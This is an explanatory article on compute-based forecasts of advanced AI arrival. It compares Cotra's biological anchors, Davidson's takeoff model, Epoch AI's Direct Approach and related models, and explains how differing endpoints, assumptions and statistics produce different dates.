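# What compute-based AI forecasts are dating: transformative AI, human-indistinguishable text, full cognitive automation and superhuman coding

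## What a compute-based forecast puts a date on

Compute-based forecasting estimates when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive. A forecaster estimates how much computation, or "compute", it would take to train an AI system with a given ability, projects how much developers will be able to buy each year, and finds the year in which they can buy enough. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec used an early version of the idea in 1988, when he predicted from the number of operations a brain performs each second that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010. The method took its present form in 2020, when Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report based on comparisons with biology, which she called "biological anchors".

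The best-known forecasts of this kind lie more than twenty years apart, and each dates a different event. Cotra's median, the date by which she gave a 50% chance, was about 2050 for when a developer could afford to train a model with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. In 2023 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, built a model on a method it named the Direct Approach and got a median of 2029 for AI text that a reader cannot tell from an expert's. Tom Davidson's model of AI "takeoff", as he first published it, gave 2040 for AI that could do all cognitive tasks. GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, gives 2034 for the automation of labour tasks in general. The model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gave 2027 to 2028 for an AI that outdoes a company's best programmers.

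### A requirement, a supply and the year they cross

Forecasters count training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Because the counts are so large, forecasters work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI put the largest training run of 2023 at around 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report, her central estimates for a transformative model ranged from about 10²⁸ to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, depending on the biological comparison. Each of these estimates is a compute requirement, meaning the amount of computation at which a modeller counts the target as reached.

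The other side of the comparison is supply. The physical FLOP of a developer's largest training run is the dollars spent on it multiplied by the FLOP that one dollar buys. For 2023, Epoch AI assumed $61 million and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which gives a little over 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Algorithms also improve, so the same chips get more done each year. To account for this, forecasters convert physical FLOP to "effective compute", the FLOP that a run would have taken with the algorithms of some fixed year. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may do as much as ten with 2020 software. Cotra stated her requirement in 2020 algorithms and Epoch AI stated the Direct Approach's in 2023 algorithms, so the two figures need converting to the same year before they are compared.

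Davidson writes the supply side as the product of software, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, so their growth rates add. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster thinks some target needs 10³¹ FLOP with 2025 algorithms. In 2025 the largest training run costs $100 million and a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP. Spending and algorithmic efficiency then each grow tenfold every five years, and FLOP per dollar grows tenfold every ten.

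| Year | Spending on the largest run | FLOP per dollar | Physical FLOP | Gain from algorithms | Effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $100 million | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁶ | none | 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | $1 billion | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 10 times | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| 2035 | $10 billion | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁹ | 100 times | 10³¹ |

The forecast in this example is 2035. Effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so a target that needs ten times as much compute would arrive in 2037, and one that needs a tenth as much would arrive in 2033. How much the choice of target changes the date depends on how fast effective compute is growing when it reaches the requirement. In real models this growth slows, because spending on one training run cannot outgrow the economy forever. In Davidson's comparison table, Cotra's method gives 2043 for a requirement of 10³³ FLOP, 2050 for 10³⁶ and 2062 for 10³⁹,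 so the first thousandfold increase adds seven years and the second adds twelve.

Forecasts of the same target can also give different dates because they make different assumptions about supply. Using the requirements distribution from Cotra's report, Davidson's model gave a median of 2043, against 2053 for Cotra's framework. His model allowed for larger spending on the final training run, and for AI that speeds up research, chip design and economic growth before it is fully capable. GATE and the AI Futures Project's models also let AI progress feed back into its own inputs. Newer data can also make the dates earlier. The AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model, which gave 2040 when he built it, gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated for the faster growth in compute and algorithms since then. Two forecasters can therefore disagree by a decade about when the same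 thing will happen, so differences in definition may not explain the whole spread.

Forecasters don't know these inputs precisely, so they usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each input from a range, finds the year when effective FLOP passes the requirement, and repeats this thousands of times. In the Direct Approach model, the probability of arrival by a given year is the share of runs that pass the requirement by then. That share was 57% for 2030 and 85% for 2050, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2025 to 2084.

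These forecasts assume that computation is the bottleneck. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language account of Cotra's report, Holden Karnofsky points out that a developer also has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the AI an enormous number of tries at the task that matters. That last step may prove prohibitively hard. Epoch AI's staff acknowledge in *GATE* (2025) that effective compute reduces all algorithmic progress to one number, although an improvement may help a large training run more than a small one, or the reverse, and that it leaves out the quantity and quality of data. A crossing year is therefore the date of a proxy that the modeller can calculate, and the endpoint readers care about may come earlier or later.

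### What the word "transformative" leaves open

The most common name for the endpoint is transformative AI (TAI), which generally means AI whose effect on the world would be at least comparable to the industrial revolution's. Cotra and Epoch AI both use the term in roughly this sense. People who worked on AI policy liked it because it covers systems that change the world without having every human ability.

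*Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares four existing definitions. Karnofsky (2016) requires a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or more significant. Allan Dafoe (2018) requires AI that "could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Baobao Zhang and Dafoe (2019) require long-term impacts that may be as profound as the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher's earlier definition requires AI to replace people in a large portion of economically useful work, such as half. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found it unclear what would count as transformative under each definition and how the definitions relate to one another. None of the four settles whether AI that replaces people in half of economically useful work would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution.

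Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed splitting the term "transformative AI" (TAI). Plain TAI would mean change on the scale of a single technology such as electricity or the internal combustion engine, and "radically transformative AI" would mean change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolutions. The forecasters did not adopt this distinction. Cotra and Epoch AI forecast the radical kind but call it TAI.

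These definitions describe an effect on society, which can't be converted directly into a number of FLOP. The modeller has to pick an ability that she expects to cause the effect and estimate the computation that ability requires. According to a footnote in Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report, Cotra would probably have used the same biological anchors under somewhat different definitions of TAI. If so, the wording of her definition had very little effect on her forecast of 2050.

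### The questions that fix an endpoint

In a review of published timelines, Epoch AI warned that the models define their targets differently and so "forecast slightly different things". The differences may be more than slight. Two forecasts share an endpoint only if they match on which tasks the AI must do, whose skill level it must reach, how its success would be judged, which event the date marks, and what conditions apply. Even then, the quoted dates can differ because they are different statistics.

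The tasks range from writing software at one company to everything that people do for pay. Davidson counts any part of a job as cognitive if the brain does it or a person could in principle do it remotely, so even a plumber's work is partly cognitive. Karnofsky means a narrower set, the activities that speed up science and technology. Seemingly small changes in wording can shift forecasts by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable.

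Forecasts also differ in the skill level they require, independent of which tasks they cover. Davidson requires the level of a human professional. The AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) must at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose estimate appears in Epoch AI's review, estimated the arrival date of a system that could pass, under hostile questioning, for a top-5% human with access to experts.

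Samotsvety's version includes its own test, but most endpoints are vague about how to judge whether they have been reached. Two forecasters who have the same tasks and skill level in mind could still disagree on whether AI had met them. Davidson is more careful than most. He says that AI can "readily" perform a task when it would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and rearrange their work around it, and when they could finish that within a year if they made it a priority, so a striking laboratory demonstration would not be enough.

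Compute-based forecasts also differ in which event they date. Several steps separate a developer being able to afford a training run from a changed economy: someone does the run, the model works, somebody operates enough copies of it to replace the people now doing the job, firms adopt it, and output responds. Cotra's forecast dates the earliest point, the year when, in the wording of Epoch AI's guide, the computation "might" become "attainable" for a development project. Davidson's date comes later, because AI "could readily automate" a task only if there is enough computing power to run AI in place of every human doing it. But he says explicitly that his date does not require AI to have had its economic impact, and he ignores the lag between developing and deploying a system. The Direct Approach post's introduction describes a forecast of when transformative AI (TAI) "will be deployed",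 but its rule counts TAI as having arrived once effective FLOP exceeds the requirement, with no deployment step.

The conditions on a forecast tend to appear in footnotes and changelogs, where they are easy to miss. Davidson's estimates of how quickly AI goes from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them exclude the possibility of an unusually large effort to slow down out of caution, such as delaying deployment by more than six months. Until January 2024, Epoch AI published its Direct Approach distribution on the assumption that TAI would arrive by 2100. Dropping that assumption moves the dates later even if no belief about AI changes, because the distribution then includes the runs in which TAI doesn't arrive this century.

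Even when people agree on the endpoint, they quote different statistics. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the modal year, which is the single most likely one, from the median arrival date, by which there is a 50% chance of arrival, and from the date a model gives in one run with every parameter at its median. The gaps can be large because forecasts of this kind have a long tail of late dates. For example, if 100 simulated runs reach the endpoint twelve times in 2030, ten times in 2031, eight times in 2032, and then twice a year from 2033 to 2067, the mode is 2030 and the median is 2042. Setting every parameter to its median can give yet another year, because the parameters multiply and feed back on each other, so median inputs need not produce the median outcome.

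At least two of the dates in the opening comparison come from running a model with one set of parameters, not from the median of many simulations. GATE's 2034 uses the model's median parameters. Davidson's 2040 uses settings he chose, while the median of his 10,000 simulations was 2043. In his summary, he also gives 2044 for his best-guess settings and says the date would be about five years earlier if extra thinking time could replace some of the training, which may explain the 2040 figure. Cotra computed a median of 2052 and rounded it to 2050 to avoid false precision. Karnofsky, describing the same report, gives roughly a 50% chance by 2055.

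In January 2026, several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed back its forecast, but they mistakenly compared its old modal year with the new model's result at median parameters. That result used the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, but the newspapers attributed it to his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's own median for artificial general intelligence had moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030.

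A model's output also differs from its maker's all-things-considered forecast, which accounts for whatever the maker thinks the model has missed. Epoch AI states that the Direct Approach results are not its researchers' all-things-considered view. When it released GATE, Epoch AI cautioned that the default settings immediately send 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development, which it called unrealistic. The *AI 2027* model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland set his own median at 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes. By the end of 2025, he thought the later date looked more accurate.

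## Cotra's biological anchors and the compute for a transformative model

Cotra's 2020 report defines transformative AI (TAI) by its effect on economic growth, but its median of about 2050 is for when a developer could afford to train a single model capable of causing that growth. Substituting a single model for the growth itself tends to make the date too late, and substituting an affordable model for a working one tends to make it too early. Cotra knew this and gave reasons for accepting both substitutions.

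### Faster growth and the model that would cause it

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, Cotra quantified the comparison with the industrial revolution. TAI would have to make economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy, which now doubles roughly every 25 years, would double every two and a half. Annual growth would rise from about 3% to about 32%.

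The definition deliberately leaves open what the AI looks like. Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to discuss an upheaval caused by AI without first settling whether one program or many would cause it, or whether a machine without feelings could count as intelligent. Filan suggested that this made the target vague. Cotra agreed that the definition wasn't concrete and said that she and her colleagues used more specific scenarios when planning.

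For the forecast, Cotra pictures a "transformative model". It is a single trained model, as OpenAI's GPT-3 was, but general enough that many copies working across the economy would bring about the transition. Cotra says that if someone released it into the world as it was then, the economy would double within a couple of years and keep accelerating.

To judge how capable such a model would have to be, Cotra started from a "virtual human", an AI that could do the range of things a human worker can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thought this would be enough to transform the economy and somewhat more than necessary, but not far more, because she didn't believe that an AI much less capable than a person in many ways would be transformative. She expected the real model to be better than people at some tasks and to have gaps elsewhere.

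The date when a single model could speed up growth tenfold is probably later than the date when AI first does so. Developers might get there sooner by training many specialised models and adding some conventional programming. Epoch AI describes training one big model as an unusually brute-force route to TAI, so the date for that route is something like a soft upper bound on when TAI arrives. Cotra still forecast a single model because it is concrete enough to have a median date and resembles the way developers already build their leading systems. She didn't estimate how many years earlier a collection of narrower systems might arrive.

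### How the target sets the compute requirement

Cotra names Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil among earlier forecasters, who tended to ask when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap. She thought this gave dates that were too early, because people would still have to find the right program to run on it. Her biological anchors estimate how much computation that search would take, which in machine learning means the computation used in training.

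She gave 5% weight to the computation a brain does while growing up, 10% to the computation done over the whole of evolution, and 10% to an estimate that uses the size of the human genome. Another 10% covered the possibility that all her anchors were far too low. The remaining 65% went to three "neural network" anchors, and these depend most on what the AI has to be able to do. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra writes the training computation for them as

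Training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*ᵅ

*F* is the computation the model does in one "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. *P* is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. *H* is the effective horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. *K* × *P*ᵅ is the number of such stretches of experience needed to train a model with *P* parameters. Cotra estimated α at about 0.8 from experiments on language models.

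The choice of target affects *F* first. Cotra put the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She subtracted one order of magnitude because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, then added two because engineered things tend to be worse than evolved ones, as early cameras were worse than eyes. The resulting model uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain.

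Letting the model fall short of a full human reduced its required size by a factor of ten. Parameters grow in proportion to *F*, so a model ten times larger takes about 10^1.8, or 60, times as much compute to train. On Davidson's conversion of Cotra's requirements into dates, her median would have been roughly four years later if she had required the model to match the human brain completely.

The target affects the horizon length much more. Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. She split the range into three anchors. Epoch AI's guide gives their central requirements and weights:

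| Anchor | Effective horizon length | Central requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |

Cotra thought that models trained with short horizons could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable human work. Her main example is answering customer service calls. A developer trains a language model on text from the internet, tunes it to predict what representatives said in recorded calls, and then improves it with ratings from customers or supervisors. Feedback comes quickly because a call lasts a few minutes and a listener can often judge a reply without hearing the rest of the call. She expected this approach to work for routine code too, which tools such as TabNine were already completing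 when she wrote.

To speed up growth, a transformative model might have to learn an unfamiliar skill as efficiently as a person does. Natural selection shaped that ability over generations that each lasted years, so training a model to have it could require feedback on a similar scale.

An AI that handles calls and routine code would therefore need about 10³² FLOP, while one that learns new trades the way people do could need 10³⁷. By Davidson's conversion, that difference of five orders of magnitude corresponds to more than a decade. So the date depended heavily on which abilities Cotra thought her definition required, even if the definition's wording hardly mattered.

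### When a developer could pay for it

Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that, from 2025, the amount developers were willing to spend on one training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country. The combined model gave about an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

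These are the chances that a developer could pay for the run. The dates are too early for faster growth, both because training and adoption come afterwards and because, as Cotra pointed out, a developer who can afford the computation may still lack the data or simulated environments to train on, even if researchers know how to train the model.

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) forecast several of the inputs to Cotra's model and also gave their own dates for TAI. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, their own dates were later than the ones her model produces from their inputs. This is some evidence that they thought affordable compute would not be enough for TAI. They may also have doubted that a comparison with the brain measures the right thing, in which case the difference has nothing to do with training or deployment.

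Cotra thought the model had errors in both directions. According to Epoch AI, she argued that it overstates the chance of TAI on short timelines, because of unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation, and understates it on long timelines, because by then researchers will probably have found routes that don't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020. The median falls in between, so the errors might roughly cancel there. She told Filan that the uncertainty from outside the model was considerable but smaller than the uncertainty within it, where the compute requirement alone spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. In 2020 her own overall probabilities were close to the model's, but this was a judgement. She had no measurement of how much later the single-model assumption made the date, or how much earlier the affordability assumption made it.

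The affordability date also suited the decision Open Philanthropy faced. Karnofsky had claimed in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of TAI within twenty years. Cotra wanted to find out whether there was a good case for a claim like that, which would justify spending more on AI risk and mean that the researchers to talk to were already working. Estimating when the computation first becomes affordable is a fairly good way to answer this question, even if the economy changes some years later.

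Karnofsky makes a similar point in the title of a later post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky severely criticised the report. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make, including some about how closely its compute estimates were tied to anyone's overall timeline.

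### Karnofsky's target: automating science

In his plain-language account of the report, Karnofsky replaces Cotra's definition with his own. He calls AI transformative if it is "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He focuses on what he calls PASTA, a process for automating scientific and technological advancement that would take over essentially all the human work involved.

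PASTA is narrower than the virtual human, since it doesn't have to do the work of a lawyer or an accountant. Karnofsky also writes of "systems", so a set of specialised models would qualify, whereas Cotra's calculation needs one model. But PASTA would have to do the laboratory work that scientists do by hand, because that would count among the activities needed to speed up science, and Cotra's virtual human can't do it as a remote worker.

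Critics have rightly complained that both definitions are vague. Cotra states exactly how much faster growth must be, but gives no test of whether a given model could cause it. Karnofsky describes the tasks, but doesn't say how much the AI must speed up science. AI that doubled the pace of discovery and AI that multiplied it by fifty could both fit his description, and they might need very different amounts of computation.

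Karnofsky used Cotra's requirement anyway. His estimate of roughly 50% by 2055 is close enough to her computed 2052 for rounding to explain the gap, so he described the target differently without changing the model's date. There is a case for reusing her requirement, since Cotra later said her own picture had been similar to his. In that picture, AI automates science, which amounts to having far more scientists, and their discoveries speed up progress further. If research is the hardest part of remote work for an AI, research tasks determine the requirement, and it matters little whether the AI can also do accounting.

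### The lower bar of 2022

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040, but other parts of her distribution shifted by different amounts.

| Probability that TAI has arrived | Year given in 2020 | Year given in 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 | 6 years |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 | 6 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 | 10 years |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 | 14 years |

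The 2022 figures are Cotra's personal probabilities, not results from rerunning the 2020 model with new inputs. She expected them to be volatile.

She listed her reasons for earlier dates roughly in order of importance, and the first was a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 she thought a transformative model would have to do almost everything that remote workers do, especially in scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine learning research and engineering tasks, because this would make AI progress many times faster. The improved AI could then automate science, which would transform the economy. She expected this to need less computation because automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and because AI development seemed easier than most fields to learn with short-horizon training.

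In Cotra's deliberately simple example, the field needs ten more years of work to train an AI scientist. If researchers suddenly had AI developers that made their work ten times faster, they would need one year.

Cotra kept the same definition of TAI but changed her mind about what kind of AI would be enough to set off the transformation. Her 2040 median therefore dates an earlier step toward the transformation than her 2050 median did. AI that automates AI research still has to produce AI that automates science before growth can speed up. If that takes a year or two, the difference between the two events hardly matters.

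They could take much longer. AI researchers need compute to run their experiments, and some of the fast benchmark progress of those years came from applying enormous amounts of it to fairly simple techniques. If compute is the main constraint, automating all the researchers might speed up the field by much less than a factor of ten. Lowering the bar would then move the forecast date forward by more than it moved the faster growth.

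Two more of Cotra's reasons follow partly from the new bar. In 2020 she had expected to need long horizons because a transformative model might have to learn new skills efficiently. By 2022 she had seen little evidence that training for this would take less compute than she had thought, but she no longer believed that the first transformative models would need to learn efficiently. She thought a coding model could speed up AI research first, even if it was trained inefficiently and stayed close to its training data, and efficient learning could come later.

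She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to around the size of a brain would be enough. Such a model has an effective horizon of about one subjective second. Her old short-horizon anchor averaged about 32 seconds, so this route would take about 30 times less compute.

The rest of her reasons for earlier dates had little to do with the target:

- She had extrapolated spending, prices and algorithms as simple trends. She now thought that investment would respond to profitable AI products, and that AI would automate part of the research before it was transformative.
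- She had given an 80% chance that scaling up the techniques of 2020 would work, and two years had passed without deep learning hitting a wall.
- Progress on some benchmarks had been notably faster than forecasters predicted.
- Her figure for the FLOP that a dollar bought in 2020 had been too low by a factor of nearly ten.

She also had smaller reasons for later dates. Companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products, which suggested that the models were less impressive than they looked or that capable models were harder to turn into economic impact. The new Chinchilla scaling research also showed that training data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, which is faster than she had assumed.

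This last reason depends on Cotra's method holding the model's size constant, based on the brain, and estimating the compute needed to train a model of that size. Some readers found it odd because they held performance constant instead. They argued that a better training recipe can't increase the compute needed for a given ability, since developers could go on using the old one. The neural network anchors use a model's size as a proxy for what it can do, and better training recipes make that proxy less reliable.

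Cotra's update doesn't give enough information to calculate how many of the ten years came from the lower bar. She ranked the bar first among the causes, but didn't give a number of years for any of them or say how far the bar had reduced her estimates of model size or horizon length. The tenfold correction to FLOP per dollar, which is unrelated to the bar, accounts for two or three years at the pace implied by Davidson's conversion. The lower bar would account for seven years by itself if it had cut her central requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³³ FLOP, but only two or three if it had cut the requirement tenfold.

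The causes also overlap, since the lower bar is part of why she took short horizons more seriously. She suspected that social pressures had affected her numbers in both directions, because a large revision might make her earlier views look unreasonable, while most people around her expected TAI soon.

Lennart Heim, who researches the supply of AI compute, adapted Cotra's framework and got a median of 2036. He warned that this is not a forecast of when a transformative model would be deployed. His date is better compared with Cotra's original 2050, which also came from the framework, than with the 2040 she reached by judgement.

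### Algorithmic progress and what it leaves for the target

By 2026 even 2040 was towards the late end of the debate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a forecast centred on the 2050s as no longer plausible and says the current debate ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Alexander found most of Cotra's premises impressively accurate but her conclusion about twenty years too late. She was nearly right about spending and hardware prices, but her large error was to assume that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Cotra said she had spent the least time on this part of the report.

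In a rough calculation, assuming that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, rather than improving by 30%, moves the crossing date from 2050 to about 2035. If spending doubles every two years, FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half, and algorithms improve by 30% a year, effective compute grows by about 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, or 9.6 from 2025 to 2050. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year instead, effective compute grows by about 0.75 orders of magnitude a year. The faster rate would already have added an extra 1.8 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2025, and the remaining 7.8 would take a little over ten years.

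This leaves out Cotra's cap on spending, which would make the new date earlier still, and any slowdown in algorithms, which would make it later. It still accounts for about fifteen of the twenty years without changing the target. Cotra's model is also sensitive to its inputs. According to *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, it gave a 2% chance of TAI by 2036 with her conservative settings, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with her aggressive ones.

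The target also affects Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress. An OpenAI study had found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score at classifying images fell 44-fold in seven years, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress for a transformative model. She argued that researchers could aim directly at a narrow task with a clear benchmark, but couldn't work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model because nobody had trained one. Such a model might also need separate advances in, for example, language, vision and motor control.

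Cotra was far too cautious about the kinds of progress that people have measured since. But any measured rate, including 200% a year, reflects how much less compute AI needs for things it can already do. If that reduction carries over only partly to a model that could speed up growth tenfold, 2035 is too early for Cotra's original target, though it may be a reasonable date for an AI that does well on today's benchmarks.

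No one can yet say how late Cotra's forecast was, because TAI in her sense has not arrived. Alexander's twenty years is the gap between her date and the dates other forecasters now expect. He calls hers a timeline for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do everything a person can, but current AGI forecasts rarely require, as hers does, an economy that doubles every two and a half years. Some of the twenty years may therefore come from comparing a demanding target with easier ones. By 2026, Cotra was giving separate probabilities for separate milestones.

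## Epoch's Direct Approach and text indistinguishable from an expert's

Cotra had to work from the brain because nobody could measure how large a transformative model would be. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) started from how well a model predicts text, which researchers measure for every language model. They worked out how good that prediction would have to be before an expert could no longer tell the model's writing from a person's, and how much computation reaching that level would take. This calculation is the core of Epoch AI's Direct Approach. It appealed partly because researchers could test it on existing models, whereas Cotra's anchors only give a prediction about human-level AI.

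### From prediction error to a judge's verdict

A language model reads text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training lowers this number, but no amount of training lowers it to zero, because people don't write predictably. Even a perfect imitator of human writers would have some loss left over, equal to the randomness (entropy) of human text. So

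loss = entropy of human text + gap

The gap is the part that comes from the model imitating imperfectly. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is measured here in nats per token, where a nat is a unit of information based on the natural logarithm.

The gap also determines how quickly a reader could distinguish the model's text from human text. Suppose that at some point in a sentence people write "however" 2% of the time and the model writes it 1% of the time. A judge who sees "however" there should double her odds that the author is human. Most tokens give much weaker evidence, and some favor the wrong author, but on average each token of human text raises the logarithm of those odds by exactly the gap.

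Barnett and Besiroglu imagine an ideal judge who knows all these probabilities. She starts out undecided, reads one token at a time, and stops when she is 90% sure. Being 90% sure means odds of 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.20. She will be right nine times in ten and wrong the tenth time, so on average she travels 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or about 1.76 nats, in the right direction. Since each token takes her one gap further,

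tokens an ideal judge needs ≈ 1.76 ÷ gap

She needs about 18 tokens if the gap is 0.1, and twice as many if the gap is half that. The formula comes from the theory of sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for independent samples. Words in a text depend on the words before them, so Barnett and Besiroglu also assume that language is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics don't drift over time and that one long enough sample is representative of the whole.

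Barnett and Besiroglu informally define a model's k-performance as the number of samples of its behaviour that a judge must see, on average, before she can reliably tell it from a human expert doing the same task. A sample can be a token or a move in a game. If a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves to recognise a chess program, its k-performance relative to her is 250. Almost all games end in fewer moves, so she will usually fail to identify the program in a single game, and they infer that it plays about as well as a grandmaster or better.

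Real judges don't know the exact probability of every word. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this with a slowdown factor, the number of times more text a human needs than the ideal judge. A judge with a slowdown of 10 moves her log-odds a tenth as far for each token. They show that this gives the same result, on average, as a judge who reads everything perfectly but only notices a tenth of the evidence. The formula becomes

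k-performance ≈ slowdown × 1.76 ÷ gap

### From the gap to training compute

A scaling law relates loss to the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. The Direct Approach uses the law that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model:

loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that DeepMind fitted to its experiments. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Barnett and Besiroglu treat *E* as the entropy of human text, so the other two terms add up to the gap between the model's loss and that entropy.

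Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the calculus. Replace *D* with *C* ÷ 6*N*, where *C* is the budget in FLOP, and find the *N* at which the slope of the loss is zero. The best split has α*A* ÷ *N*^α equal to β*B* ÷ *D*^β, and it gives

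*N* = *G* × (*C* ÷ 6)^(β ÷ (α+β)) and *D* = (1 ÷ *G*) × (*C* ÷ 6)^(α ÷ (α+β))

where *G* = (α*A* ÷ β*B*)^(1 ÷ (α+β)). Putting these back into the law leaves the gap as a single power of compute:

gap = *K* × (*C* ÷ 6)^−γ, where γ = αβ ÷ (α+β) and *K* = *A* × *G*^−α + *B* × *G*^β

Epoch AI's staff put an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens on the k-performance that a transformative model would need. The distribution is lognormal, so its median is the geometric mean of those bounds, about 21,000. Their median slowdown was 53.1. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) lists DeepMind's unrounded coefficients as *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849.

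1. Evidence needed for 90% confidence: 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.758 nats.
2. Tolerated gap: 53.1 × 1.758 ÷ 21,000 = 0.00444 nats per token.
3. γ = (0.3392 × 0.2849) ÷ (0.3392 + 0.2849) = 0.1548.
4. *G* = (137.9 ÷ 117.0)^(1 ÷ 0.6241) = 1.30.
5. *K* = 406.4 × 1.30^−0.3392 + 410.7 × 1.30^0.2849 = 371.8 + 442.6 = 814.4.
6. *C* ÷ 6 = (814.4 ÷ 0.00444)^(1 ÷ 0.1548), which is about 183,000^6.46, or 10³⁴.
7. *C* = 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

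The requirement is about 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2023 algorithms, for a model with 4 × 10¹⁵ parameters trained on 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens. (Epoch AI's post prints *A* as 306, but using that figure would only lower the answer by a factor of about two.)

Line 6 makes the method very sensitive to its inputs. The gap shrinks only as the 0.155th power of compute, so halving it takes about a hundred times as much compute. Yuxi Liu's 2024 essay explaining the Direct Approach gives the rule of thumb that a hundred times the compute lets a model produce twice as much text before a judge identifies it. Ten times as much text takes about three million times the compute.

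### Why Epoch calls it an upper bound

None of this arithmetic involves the economy, but Epoch AI, like Cotra, defines TAI by its economic effect. Epoch AI's researchers think that a model whose papers experts can't tell from real ones would have automated scientific research, and that cheaply automating a task like that would probably speed up economic growth a great deal.

Epoch therefore anchored k-performance to the length of a scientific manuscript. It estimated that an average paper is about 5,600 tokens long, so its median requirement is a model that an expert could recognise only after reading nearly four papers' worth of text.

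The reasoning depends on the claim that a model must be at least as competent as an expert if its output is indistinguishable from the expert's. If a model's programs were worse than a programmer's, a judge could identify the model by their defects. But a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a human. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of Go, where a program can be extremely strong and still play in a way that no human would. A developer might therefore find a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating scientists so closely that nobody notices. For this reason Epoch AI calls the requirement a soft upper bound. If the inputs are right, TAI should need no more than this amount of compute, and it may need much less.

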